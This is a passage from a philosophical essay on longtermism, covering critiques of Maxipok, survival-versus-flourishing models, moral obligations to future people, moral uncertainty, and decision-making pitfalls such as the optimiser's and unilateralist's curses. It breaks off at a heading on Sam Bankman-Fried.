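The result depends on the danger passing within a century. If a 1% risk recurred in each of the next six centuries, humanity would have only a 94.1% chance of surviving them all, and a government that removed the risk throughout would be the better choice. But this doesn't justify Maxipok, because we still have to weigh the lives saved against the damage to the future, and Maxipok leaves out the damage.

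Another defence of Maxipok is that only catastrophes have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a lock-in of laws or power could last just as long. They add that people who expect the effects of everything short of extinction to fade should not accept Maxipok either. Those people should aim only to keep some civilisation of human origin going, and an AI that replaced us would arguably count as one. In that case, preventing an AI takeover, a priority for most people who worry about existential risk, would not serve that goal.

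### Whether good civilisations converge

Bostrom suggested that many civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path once they were good enough. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If every civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value went on to achieve 90%, few futures would end up between those two levels.

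Great wealth might lead even people who care very little about morality to spend most of their money on doing good. Spending on ourselves satisfies us less and less as we get richer, while spending on others can go on doing as much good as before. Suppose such a person's satisfaction is √x + y/1,000, where x is the number of pounds they spend on themselves and y the number they spend on doing good. Once x reaches 250,000, they get more satisfaction from giving away the next pound than from spending it on themselves. With £1 billion, they would keep £250,000 and give away the other 99.975%.

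MacAskill and Assadi reply that people might not spend their spare wealth on what is good. One person might collect galaxies as others collect stamps, and another might build endless temples to a favourite god. A dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of changing course. The reply seems right, because wealth helps people get what they want but does not make them want the same things.

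### Whether value has a low ceiling

Another defence of Dichotomy is that a very good future is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Most of us would choose this utopia for certain over a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. An upper limit on value would explain this preference, and if the limit were low enough, nearly every future without a catastrophe would come close to it.

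But the limit can't be too low. If the present world were already close to it, the future could add little value, and there would be no strong case for longtermism.

The larger problem is that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in agony. Someone can gamble on a technology that will either end their lives painlessly or make this hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. That threshold seems plausible, and it implies that the badness of suffering grows in proportion to its amount, even at enormous scales.

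There are about 10²² star systems within our reach. If the value of happiness has a low upper limit but the badness of suffering has no limit, filling all those systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that outcome would make human survival bad in expectation. People who accept this view of value should therefore reject Maxipok, since it tells them to prevent extinction.

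### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Dichotomy could also be true if one way of using resources were far better than all others. Suppose pleasure is all that matters, and some arrangement of matter produces a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as anything else people are likely to build. MacAskill and Assadi call the best such arrangement "valorium". A civilisation that built it across many star systems would create enormous value, while one that used the same resources for any of the likely alternatives would create at most a thousandth as much.

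The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same.

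MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In one, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the other, you have three days of the best experience possible for any being, then feel neither good nor bad for the rest. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the first suggests that the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as your own best. Most people's intuitions probably favour the first, though we may be unable to imagine what the second would be like.

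MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the view, but they reject one popular argument for it. Almost every *possible* arrangement of matter is worthless, but that doesn't mean almost every *likely* one is. We expect a car factory to produce cars, even though almost no arrangement of metal is a working car.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, the people who want to make it may control only part of space. If they hold 30% of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of what it could be. If the chance of survival is 90%, raising their share by one percentage point, to 31%, would do three times as much good as cutting existential risk by one percentage point.

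The argument is strongest if a few large groups divide space between them. If thousands of independent groups divided it, their good and bad choices would tend to average out, and nobody could do much to change the average. Preventing extinction might then be the main way to affect the total.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument appeals to uncertainty. If we give some credence to a theory on which futures fall into two clusters, and some to a theory on which they vary continuously, combining the two puts many futures between the clusters.

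This fails if much more is at stake on the two-cluster theory, because that theory would then dominate the combination. Someone might say that much more is at stake on a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses. MacAskill and Assadi reply that, by the same reasoning, a theory on which it is 100,000 times better would get even more weight, and one on which it is ten billion times better would get more still. The expected value of the best use would then be undefined, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Their reply is reasonable but awkward for longtermists, because their largest estimates of the future's value also come from giving weight to extreme possibilities.

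### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, uses a simpler model:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S, for *surviving*, is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. F, for *flourishing*, is how good we should expect the future to be if we do, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. That future is so good that we should expect only a one in 10,000 chance of doing better.

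MacAskill suggests that survival might be 80% and flourishing 10%, which makes the future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Perfect survival would multiply this by 1.25, to 10%, and perfect flourishing would multiply it by ten, to 80%. The table shows other combinations from the series, and its last column compares the two possible gains.

| Survival | Flourishing | Value now | With perfect survival | With perfect flourishing | Gain from flourishing ÷ gain from survival |
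|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 50% | 65% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 80% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 5% | 95% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 99% | 9,801 |

In the second row, raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

These figures don't measure how much of the possible gain a donor can achieve. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers existential risk by one in 100,000. With flourishing at 10%, that reduction is worth a millionth of the best feasible future. To do as much good by improving the surviving future, $1 billion would have to raise flourishing by about one part in 800,000. Nobody has any data on how easy such a small increase would be to achieve.

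MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, this would make flourishing about 100 times the better investment. They claim only that it is at least comparable, which seems wise because the inputs are all guesses.

They also point out that survival and flourishing may not be independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and flourishing is 10%. But if we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, because that is where most catastrophes would happen. Expected flourishing in the future we saved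 is then only 1.9%, so saving it is worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the averages.

### Why near-best futures may be a narrow target

The case for working on flourishing depends on F being low. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) (2025) summarise the reasons to think F is low. They call a future worth at least 90% of the best feasible one a *eutopia*, and argue that we probably won't reach one unless people deliberately work out what is best and try to achieve it.

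The value of a future may be the product of several factors, so a very low score on one factor can ruin it. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected average is 0.5 and the expected product is about 0.03.

The factors could include many questions that people may get wrong even when they are rich and content:

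- **Population.** The best future might contain a huge number of modestly happy lives or a smaller number of excellent ones, depending on which theory of value is right.
- **Digital minds.** If people own them as software, they may live much worse lives than they could have. If they have votes and multiply quickly, they may soon outnumber humans and take control.
- **Welfare.** If only conscious experience matters, a rich culture full of friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported much more bliss. If friendship and achievement also matter, a galaxy of blissful machines may be almost worthless.
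- **Space.** Letting people claim whatever stars they reach first could give a few of them nearly everything. Equal shares could leave most stars with owners who have no good use for them.

Someone who accepts the total view can answer the first question, but on that view only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible total value.

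Views with an upper limit on value are often just as demanding. If we measure good and bad things separately and apply the same limit to each, one star system full of suffering could cancel more than half of the value of a civilisation spread over 10²² systems.

Carl Shulman raised an objection in the comments. If the value of the future is extremely fragile, it will still be a tiny fraction of the maximum after any improvement we make. A tenfold improvement might only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the value of the best feasible future. We can do far more good in worlds where society would get nearly everything right as long as nothing went badly wrong, for example by preventing a dictatorship.

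MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors. In the model above, perfecting one factor out of 100 would leave the expected value below 10⁻²⁹, while perfecting one out of five would raise it from 0.03 to 0.06. Moorhouse added that we could also make the factors succeed or fail together. If all five always had the same score, the expected product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, even though no factor had improved on average. Better ways of making collective decisions might have this effect, because they would help with every question at once.

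Measuring futures against the best feasible one can also mislead. A contributor to *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns that a very low score makes a future sound barren, when it might be a world like ours without the harm and pain.

### Viatopia as an intermediate goal

If the target is narrow and nobody knows where it is, we can't aim at it directly. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming first for a *viatopia*, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill, its author, compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will help.

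He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which many people have tried to do, with results that appal later generations. He also contrasts it with solving urgent problems one at a time. That approach gives no guidance when many large problems arrive together, as he expects if AI comes to far exceed human abilities. For instance, it doesn't help us decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to make better decisions.

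His provisional list of requirements for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People would keep many options open, think carefully about their values and debate them in ways that favoured better arguments. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection" that he and Ord promoted earlier, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes time to work out what to do with the future.

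MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This partly conflicts with keeping options open, since a mistake in the arrangements would be just as hard to correct. Someone certain that total value is what matters may have another reason to hesitate, because people in a viatopia might reflect carefully and choose a different goal. Such a person should support a viatopia only if they expect careful reflection to favour the total view, or doubt they could do better by pursuing total value directly.

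In practice, the proposals are less ambitious. MacAskill and Assadi suggest adding expiry dates to major treaties, temporarily banning claims on space resources, and ensuring that no single company or country controls advanced AI. They would prioritise any "grand challenge", meaning an event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

### How much of Maxipok survives

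Improving values and institutions may be much harder than reducing risk. A single country can stockpile masks or build shelters against a pandemic, whereas laws on digital minds or the ownership of stars need widespread agreement. People who profit from owning AI systems may resist giving them rights. Work on these questions may also come too late if AI advances quickly, or be redundant if later people have much better advice. MacAskill and Trammell say their argument is most likely to fail on tractability. They reply that preventing an AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade earlier, until research and new organisations gave people useful things to do. This is encouraging, but it is only one favourable example, picked in hindsight.

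People also agree less about what counts as an improvement than about preventing catastrophe. Rival governments can all want to avoid extinction while disagreeing about religion, democracy and the treatment of animals. Efforts to shape which values last could therefore cancel each other out or start a struggle for control, and it is hard to know which side a maximiser should support.

Defenders of Maxipok can also point out that Bostrom called it a rule of thumb. Such a rule can give the wrong answer about a world government and still work better than the alternatives in most cases. A rule that is never wrong, such as "do whatever is best", doesn't help anyone choose. MacAskill and Assadi show that Maxipok has exceptions, but not that people would usually do better by looking for other ways to improve the future than by following it.

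Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions. Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, but *Better Futures* counts a future as survival if it achieves more than about 0.1% of the best feasible value. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving in this weaker sense, and one in ten surviving futures is near-best while the rest achieve only 0.2%. Flourishing is then about 10%, as in MacAskill's example. By Bostrom's definition, though, the chance of an OK outcome is only 8%, so someone following Maxipok would already try to turn the poor futures into near-best ones. The two approaches conflict more clearly when a change is lasting but modest, like the 5% loss under the world government.

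## Whether anyone is obliged to maximise

Knowing which option would add the most value to the future doesn't settle whether anyone has to choose it. Many moral philosophers accept two limits on the duty to do what is best. *Prerogatives* permit us to favour our own lives and projects, so a healthy person may keep both kidneys even though one would save a stranger. *Constraints* forbid some acts however much good they would do, so a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Utilitarians reject both limits. Anyone who accepts these limits needs a further argument to show that the value of the far future gives us a duty to promote it.

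### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill offer such an argument:

1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious constraint applies and any prerogatives are fairly weak, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions facing agents today meet all three conditions.
3. Therefore, in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

If near-best options are also near-best for the far future, deontic strong longtermism follows. This is weaker than a duty to maximise because it requires only a near-best option and doesn't apply when helping the future would violate someone's rights.

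The first premise is only that minor considerations give way when enough is at stake. We seem to accept this in wartime, when people lose the freedom to buy luxuries or stay with their families. Someone can accept this premise and still believe that a parent may always save their own child, and that nobody may ever torture.

The second premise is more plausible for some decisions than for others. A donor who has already set aside $10,000 for charity gives up little by choosing one charity over another, and the gift violates nobody's rights. Greaves and MacAskill find it less clear how much of our income we have to give away. They also claim very high stakes only for their main and low estimates of the future population, so it is unclear whether the stakes are very high under their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives.

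The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise. She thinks we have to help others often enough, but we don't have to pick the option that helps most, even when it would require little sacrifice. Richard Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, imagines someone whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. He argues that it would be indecent not to press it, however much that person had already done for music or education. Unruh could treat rescue as a separate, stricter duty, but she would then have to explain why preventing a catastrophe doesn't count as rescue.

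Chappell adds that good people ask what is most worth doing, not only what duty requires. He finds the first premise indisputable if "ought" is used in this sense. This reading makes the argument easier to accept, but its conclusion no longer implies that people who ignore the far future do anything wrong.

### How much the far future could demand

Samuel Scheffler proposed that we may count our own welfare for more than other people's. On the simplest version, an act is required only if it maximises

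own welfare + (1/k) × everyone else's welfare

If k is 1,000, you don't have to give up your life to save fewer than 1,000 others. That would protect most people from extreme demands to relieve poverty.

Suppose you may give your own interests k times as much weight as other people's. Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* calculates how large k would have to be once we count future people. With 10¹⁶ of them, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation, so you may refuse to die to achieve that cut only if k is above 100 million. If we give a 1% credence to space settlement and digital minds, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation, and k has to exceed 10²⁰ for you to refuse. But a k that large would also let you refuse a one-in-ten-billion risk of death when taking it was certain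 to save everyone alive.

Economists have met the same problem in deciding how much a society should save. In a simple model, the best share of output to save is

(r − δ) / (η × r)

where r is the return on savings, δ is the risk of extinction and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With r at 4%, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, each generation should save 97.5% of its output. Raising η to 2 halves this, but it makes the demands of poverty more extreme. Someone who spends $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1% loss to someone who lives on $360.

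Some utilitarians blame these demands on the terrible state of the world. In the savings model, though, everyone within a generation is equally rich, so poverty can't be the cause.

Another proposal, from the philosopher Liam Murphy, is that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their share. This limits what we owe to the poor, because each rich person's share would be small. Mogensen points out that it has the opposite effect for the far future. In Thorstad's model, surviving this century is worth five centuries if the later risk is 20% per century, but a thousand if it is 0.1%. The more careful we assume later generations will be, the more we achieve by surviving, so the more we have to do.

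Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if morality limits the total sacrifice it can require, hardly anyone in a rich country is near that limit. This is a good defence of doing more than we do now. If the limit were 10% of income, their argument could still determine where that 10% goes, but someone trying to maximise total value would give more.

### Many small chances against one certain claim

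In a case from T. M. Scanlon, Jones lies trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we should free him, however large the audience.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen treats this case as a counterexample to the idea that high enough stakes decide what we ought to do. The viewers' enjoyment can add up to any amount, and nobody would have to break a constraint or make a personal sacrifice to let the match continue. It seems better to spare many people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and we can repeat this comparison with milder pains and larger crowds until we reach viewers who are merely annoyed. If betterness is transitive, the outcome in which Jones suffers is better, which counts against the reply that freeing him has the better outcome.

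The same steps don't show that we *ought* to leave him there, because "ought to do this rather than that" may not be transitive. Mogensen borrows an example about a runaway train:

- You ought to divert it from five people towards one, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five.
- You ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone in front of it, leaving them with a life barely worth living.
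- Yet if the person you could push is the one whom the diverted train would kill, pushing is better for them and worse for nobody. So it isn't true that you ought to divert the train rather than push them.

In the discussion under his post, Chappell objects that it is incoherent to think you ought to do something while hoping you fail. Anyone who frees Jones while believing the world would be better if he stayed trapped seems to be in this position.

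Each person would lose far more from human extinction than from missing an hour of football, so the objection has to be that one donor gives each future person only a minute *chance* of a good life, while bednets do much more for particular children. Mogensen rejects the strongest form of this view. Suppose we can either save one dying patient or vaccinate a billion people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying without the vaccine. Vaccination would save about 1,000 lives, and it would be absurd to save the one patient instead just because each vaccine recipient's risk is small.

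Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, whose choice would make little difference to any particular person. But they concede that such examples don't involve leaving identified people to die. The vaccine comparison is also imperfect, because the vaccine would almost certainly save somebody, while a donation to reduce existential risk almost certainly saves nobody. Still, if a catastrophe did happen, each victim would lose as much as a child who dies of malaria. The remaining objection is mostly a doubt about acting on tiny probabilities.

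### The constraint against harm

A constraint against harming people doesn't seem to weaken with time. The Philosopher describes an example of MacAskill's in which someone leaves broken glass on a mountain path and a girl cuts herself on it. The person is to blame whether she cuts herself the next day or a century later.

However, the constraint against doing harm would forbid almost everything if it applied to every consequence of what we do. Suppose that driving to the shops delays other people slightly, and that a thousand people are eventually born in place of a thousand others as a result. If 1% of either group would kill someone in an accident, the drive leads to ten deaths and saves about ten other people. If harming someone is twice as bad as saving someone is good, the harm outweighs the benefit by 20 to 10, and you should have stayed at home. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the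 paralysis argument. They suggest that people who accept the constraint could avoid paralysis by devoting themselves to the long-term future, since the good they could do there might outweigh these harms.

A simpler reply is that the constraint forbids only acts that raise someone's risk on the evidence available. Leaving broken glass on a path raises the risk to whoever walks there later. The remote effects of driving to the shops are as likely to prevent any given person's accident as to cause one, so they give nobody grounds for complaint. On this reading, ordinary life is permissible, and we don't need to appeal to the far future to justify it.

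Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument could justify atrocities. They think the constraints against atrocities are absolute or nearly so, and that some other option can almost always do about as much long-term good. The second claim is a prediction about the options people will face, and a committed maximiser, who doesn't accept the constraints, can rely only on that prediction.

### Duties to people now alive

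We may also owe more to our families, compatriots and contemporaries than to people in the distant future. In a *Summary thread* on the 2025 Oxford volume, Stefan Schubert and colleagues report that people who favour their compatriots over foreigners are also more likely to favour present people over future ones. When the researchers told American participants that the people needing help would live far in the future, the participants became more willing to choose a global charity over a national one. These findings don't show whether such partiality is justified.

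Helping the far future can mean withholding badly needed help from people in poverty now. The philosopher David Sobel defended utilitarianism by arguing that rival theories demand more of the poor, who die when the rich keep their money. Mogensen observes that this defence fails if utilitarians should direct the money to the far future, because the poor then go without help under utilitarianism too. Failing to spend the money on the far future would not make most future people worse off, because different people would exist instead.

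The conflict may be smaller in practice. *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making* summarises Lundgren and Kudlek (2024) as arguing that the interests of people alive now and the next few generations already make it urgent to reduce existential risk. We can test this with Greaves and MacAskill's figures, on which spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 of them in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000. But those figures assume a risk of only 0.1%. If the risk is 5% and the money still removes a hundredth of it, the spending saves four million people in expectation, sixteen times as many as bednets. Someone who cares only about present people could then agree with longtermists about where to give.

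### Whether we can wrong people by not creating them

Most of the value in the longtermist's calculation comes from people who may never exist. A couple who choose to have no children don't seem to wrong the children they might have had. If we have a duty to bring about a larger or happier future population, breaking it would have to be wrong even though it wrongs none of the people who would otherwise have existed.

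Mogensen doubts that there is such a duty. He imagines a woman named Hiroko, whose own life will go equally well whatever she decides. If she conceives now, an infection will cause her child to be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. He assumes that blindness makes a life somewhat worse, but still well worth living, and compares three choices:

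- If her only options are a blind child and no child, she may have the blind child.
- If her only options are a sighted child and no child, she may have no child.
- If her options are a blind child now and a sighted child later, it is hard to explain why she may not have the blind child.

Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better, but doubts that Hiroko has to wait. He then argues that higher stakes don't change this. If she may choose not to wait once, she may presumably do so a billion times, and the total loss of value could be as large as we like. If he is right, we may be free to leave the far future less happy than it could have been.

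He also distinguishes a reason's power to *justify* an act from its power to *require* it. Rhys Southan, in his summary of the paper, gives the example that saving a stranger at great risk to yourself can justify breaking an important promise, although you don't have to take the risk. Working for a happier far future might similarly justify neglecting some of our duties to people alive now, without itself being obligatory. But someone who ignores the far future to play video games has no such excuse for neglecting those duties.

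Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments have a duty to limit climate change, even though most of the damage will fall on people whose existence depends on which policies governments choose. The climate case seems a better guide to our obligations regarding the far future than Hiroko's choice. Most of us think people have a special freedom to decide which children to have, and a government choosing an energy policy has no comparable freedom.

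Mogensen's argument also leaves some duties to future people intact. Tay-Sachs disease, which kills some infants after lives of severe suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, there would be more than 30 billion cases among 10¹⁶ future people. Most philosophers agree that we have strong reasons not to create such lives. Chappell argues that if we can avoid creating a miserable person for that person's sake, we can also create a happy person for that person's sake. Many people reject this symmetry, and for them the strongest duties to the far future concern suffering.

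### Being unsure which moral theory is right

Someone who can't decide between these views could give each a probability and average their verdicts. Suppose a donor with $10,000 has 10% confidence in the total view and 90% in a view on which only people now alive have claims on us. On the restricted estimate, the expected numbers of lives are:

| Use of $10,000 | Total view | Present people only | Weighted average |
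|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10,000 | 0.8 | about 1,000 |
| Bednets | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

AI safety comes out ahead by a factor of 400, even though the donor thinks the total view is probably false. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the total view is right would be enough to favour AI safety.

*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. This is right when we are uncertain about facts, such as how many people will live, because we can count lives in the same units whichever facts are true. It is less clear when we are uncertain which moral theory is true. Averaging two theories, weighted by their probabilities, assumes that a life saved has the same importance on both, but neither theory includes a way to compare its units with the other's.

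One alternative scores the options from 0 to 1 under each theory, with 1 for the option that theory ranks best and 0 for the worst. AI safety then scores 0.1 overall and bednets 0.9. Another divides the money in proportion to the donor's confidence in each theory, giving $1,000 to AI safety and $9,000 to bednets. Under either method, the theory with the largest numbers doesn't automatically decide where all the money goes.

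These methods have problems of their own. An equal range gives the small difference between 0.8 and 2.5 lives as much weight as the difference between 2.5 and 10,000. Adding a third charity could also change the scores of the first two. Philosophers haven't agreed on a method, so a donor can't use moral uncertainty as a neutral way to settle the dispute.

People who are unsure which moral theory is right can choose more easily when one theory requires an act and the others only permit it. A donor undecided between Greaves and MacAskill's view and Mogensen's does nothing wrong on either view by helping the far future, as long as doing so breaks no duty to people alive now.

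### Caring about the far future for our own sake

In *Prudential Longtermism*, a chapter of the Oxford volume, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that we might have reason to care about the far future even if merely possible people don't count. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if our acts affect that person's expected well-being mainly through their effects in the far future. It could be true of people alive today because there is a small chance that anti-ageing treatments or mind uploading will let them live for an extremely long time.

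Suppose someone would ordinarily live another 40 years but has a 0.1% chance of living for a million years. That chance adds 1,000 years to their life expectancy, so most of their expected life lies in the far future. If this is true of many people, even person-affecting views may support longtermism.

The argument doesn't necessarily favour reducing existential risk over other ways of saving lives. On the cautious figures above, bednets save about three times as many people now alive as AI safety does. If all of those people have the same chance of a very long life, that chance raises the value of saving each of them equally, so bednets keep their advantage. Prudential longtermism matters more for acts that change people's chance of a very long life, or how good such a life would be.

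It also assumes that the person alive in a million years would still be you in the sense that matters. Parfit thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees and depends on things like how many memories and intentions connect you to your later self. If these connections fade over a few centuries, you may have little self-interested reason to care about most of those million years.

### Eigenism

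Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, builds an ethical theory on such connections. He designed it for AI systems, which people can copy, pause and merge, and then applied it to humans. An agent u should maximise

Sᵤ = Σ cᵤ(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the well-being of individual i, and cᵤ(i) is how much of the agent's own pattern that individual carries, on a scale from 0 to 1. A human's pattern includes memories, values and relationships. An egoist counts only themselves, and a utilitarian gives everyone a weight of 1. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between. If a parent's connection to their child is 0.2 and to each of two strangers is 0.001, saving the child counts for a hundred times as much as saving both strangers.

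Hendrycks rejects strong longtermism because he expects our connections to future people to weaken with time. On his view, we have strong reasons to look after the world of our children and grandchildren, but little reason to sacrifice present people for strangers a million years from now. The view also makes the non-identity problem easier, because a reckless policy can damage the continuation of our own pattern even if it makes no particular person worse off.

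Large numbers of people matter less on this theory because Hendrycks divides the credit for any shared part of a pattern among everyone who carries it. Suppose a billion people have a well-being of 10, and newcomers would share 20% of their community's pattern, such as a common language. That part contributes 0.2 × 10, or 2. Adding 100 trillion newcomers with a well-being of 1 would reduce the contribution to about 0.2. The community should therefore not add them, however many there are, and the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow.

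The same rule is much less attractive when applied to suffering. If the newcomers were in agony at −10, the shared part would contribute about −2. Doubling their number to 200 trillion would make almost no difference, even though another 100 trillion people would be suffering.

The claim that connections weaken is also open to doubt. Hendrycks cites a theorem from information theory, which states that passing information along a chain can't increase how much we can learn from it about the original. But the theorem doesn't determine how quickly information is lost, and careful digital copying can keep losses extremely low. An eigenist who could preserve their values and memories for a million years would have a strong reason to do so, and might then care a great deal about a distant future filled with people like themselves.

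## What happens when a few act on the goal

Someone who accepts a duty to improve the far future may still do worse by asking, before every choice, which option adds most to total value. Philosophers distinguish a *standard*, which determines whether one act or outcome is better than another, from a *decision procedure*, which is how a person chooses. Sidgwick held that universal happiness could be the ultimate standard even if universal benevolence was not always the best motive. Beckstead gives the example of a financial trader who earns more by following simple rules.

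### Why a maximiser might follow rules

Suppose a financier could raise $1 billion for work on existential risk by lying to investors. If the lie is exposed, donors will leave and the cause will lose $10 billion. The lie then has a positive expected return only if the chance of exposure is below one in eleven, or about 9%. This threshold is the same however large the future is, so the financier can't justify the lie by appealing to 10²⁴ future people. A larger future raises the number of lives lost with each dollar by as much as it raises the number gained.

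A financier pursuing this goal who put the chance of exposure at 5% would go ahead with a fraud, but people planning a fraud are poor judges of whether they will get away with it. A firm rule against lying protects them from this mistake. Keeping promises also lets other people lend money or share information without checking everything first.

Cooperating with people who hold other values can be worthwhile in the same way. If two groups with equal chances of winning fight over 100 star systems, and the war destroys 20, each can expect 40 on average. They would get 50 each by dividing the stars peacefully. A maximiser might do even better by trading with people who care mainly about Earth, since they may give up distant stars in return for Earth's protection.

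These arguments support a rule only while following it does more good than breaking it. Sidgwick accepted that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. A maximiser who is sure that nobody will find out may have no reason to be honest, so other people have some reason not to trust maximisers. Someone who accepts a rule against lying for the rule's own sake still has a reason to be honest even when nobody will find out.

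### Overestimating one's own influence

People who think they are unusually influential can easily be wrong about whether their effect is good or bad. For example, the company leading a race to build a dangerous technology might have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful founder, who would run only a 5% risk, considers joining the race. Her entry would make everyone hurry, adding two percentage points to the risk whoever wins.

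If the founder has a 60% chance of taking the lead, the overall risk falls to 9%:

0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 12% = 9%

If her chance is only 30%, the risk rises to 10.5%, and she should stay out. She needs at least a 40% chance to do any good. Ambitious people tend to overrate both their chances and their carefulness, and either error would make her think she had a duty to take part when doing so would be harmful.

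### When the measure of value is wrong

A small error in someone's idea of what is good may do little harm until they have the power to act on it fully. Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and freedom, and its value is its pleasure multiplied by its freedom. A planner measures only pleasure.

| Pleasure (the planner's measure) | Freedom | True value |
|---|---|---|
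| 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A weak planner might move society from the first row to the second and do some good. An all-powerful planner would continue to the last row, and the planner's measure would rise with each row. Early success is therefore poor evidence that pushing harder is safe.

Even with the right measure, comparing more projects makes a donor more likely to overestimate the one that looks best. Suppose every project is truly worth 10 units, but the donor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking of ten projects will seem to be worth about 18 on average, and the best-looking of a thousand about 26. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. Longtermists are especially exposed to it because they compare many speculative projects and rarely find out how they turned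 out.

### The unilateralist's curse

Errors also get worse when several people can each act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose five laboratories have each worked out how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would help vaccine makers but also terrorists, and the net effect would be a loss of 1 unit of value. The laboratories don't know this, so each makes its own honest estimate of the effect. The estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.5 and +0.4, and their average of −0.9 is close to the true value. The four laboratories with negative estimates keep quiet, but the one with a positive estimate publishes, and the others can't undo it.

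The result doesn't depend on anyone being reckless or selfish. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would help. The next table shows the chance that publication goes ahead under different rules, both in this case and if publication were really worth +1.

| Who decides | Harmful (−1) | Beneficial (+1) |
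|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, alone | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five can publish | 58% | 99.99% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote nearly removes the danger, with little downside. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic laboratory can block a useful publication.

When laboratories cannot vote on whether to publish, one that favours publishing can ask why others with the same information and the same power have not done so. Their decision not to publish is evidence that it has overestimated the value of publishing. This evidence is weaker if the others never considered publishing, or if they all relied on the same mistaken study. A shared mistake of that kind would also make a vote less helpful.

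A maximiser has particular reason to worry about the curse. Someone who cares about an enormous future will expect very large gains from acting on a favourable estimate, but the losses are just as large if the estimate is wrong.

### The case of Sam Bankman-Fried

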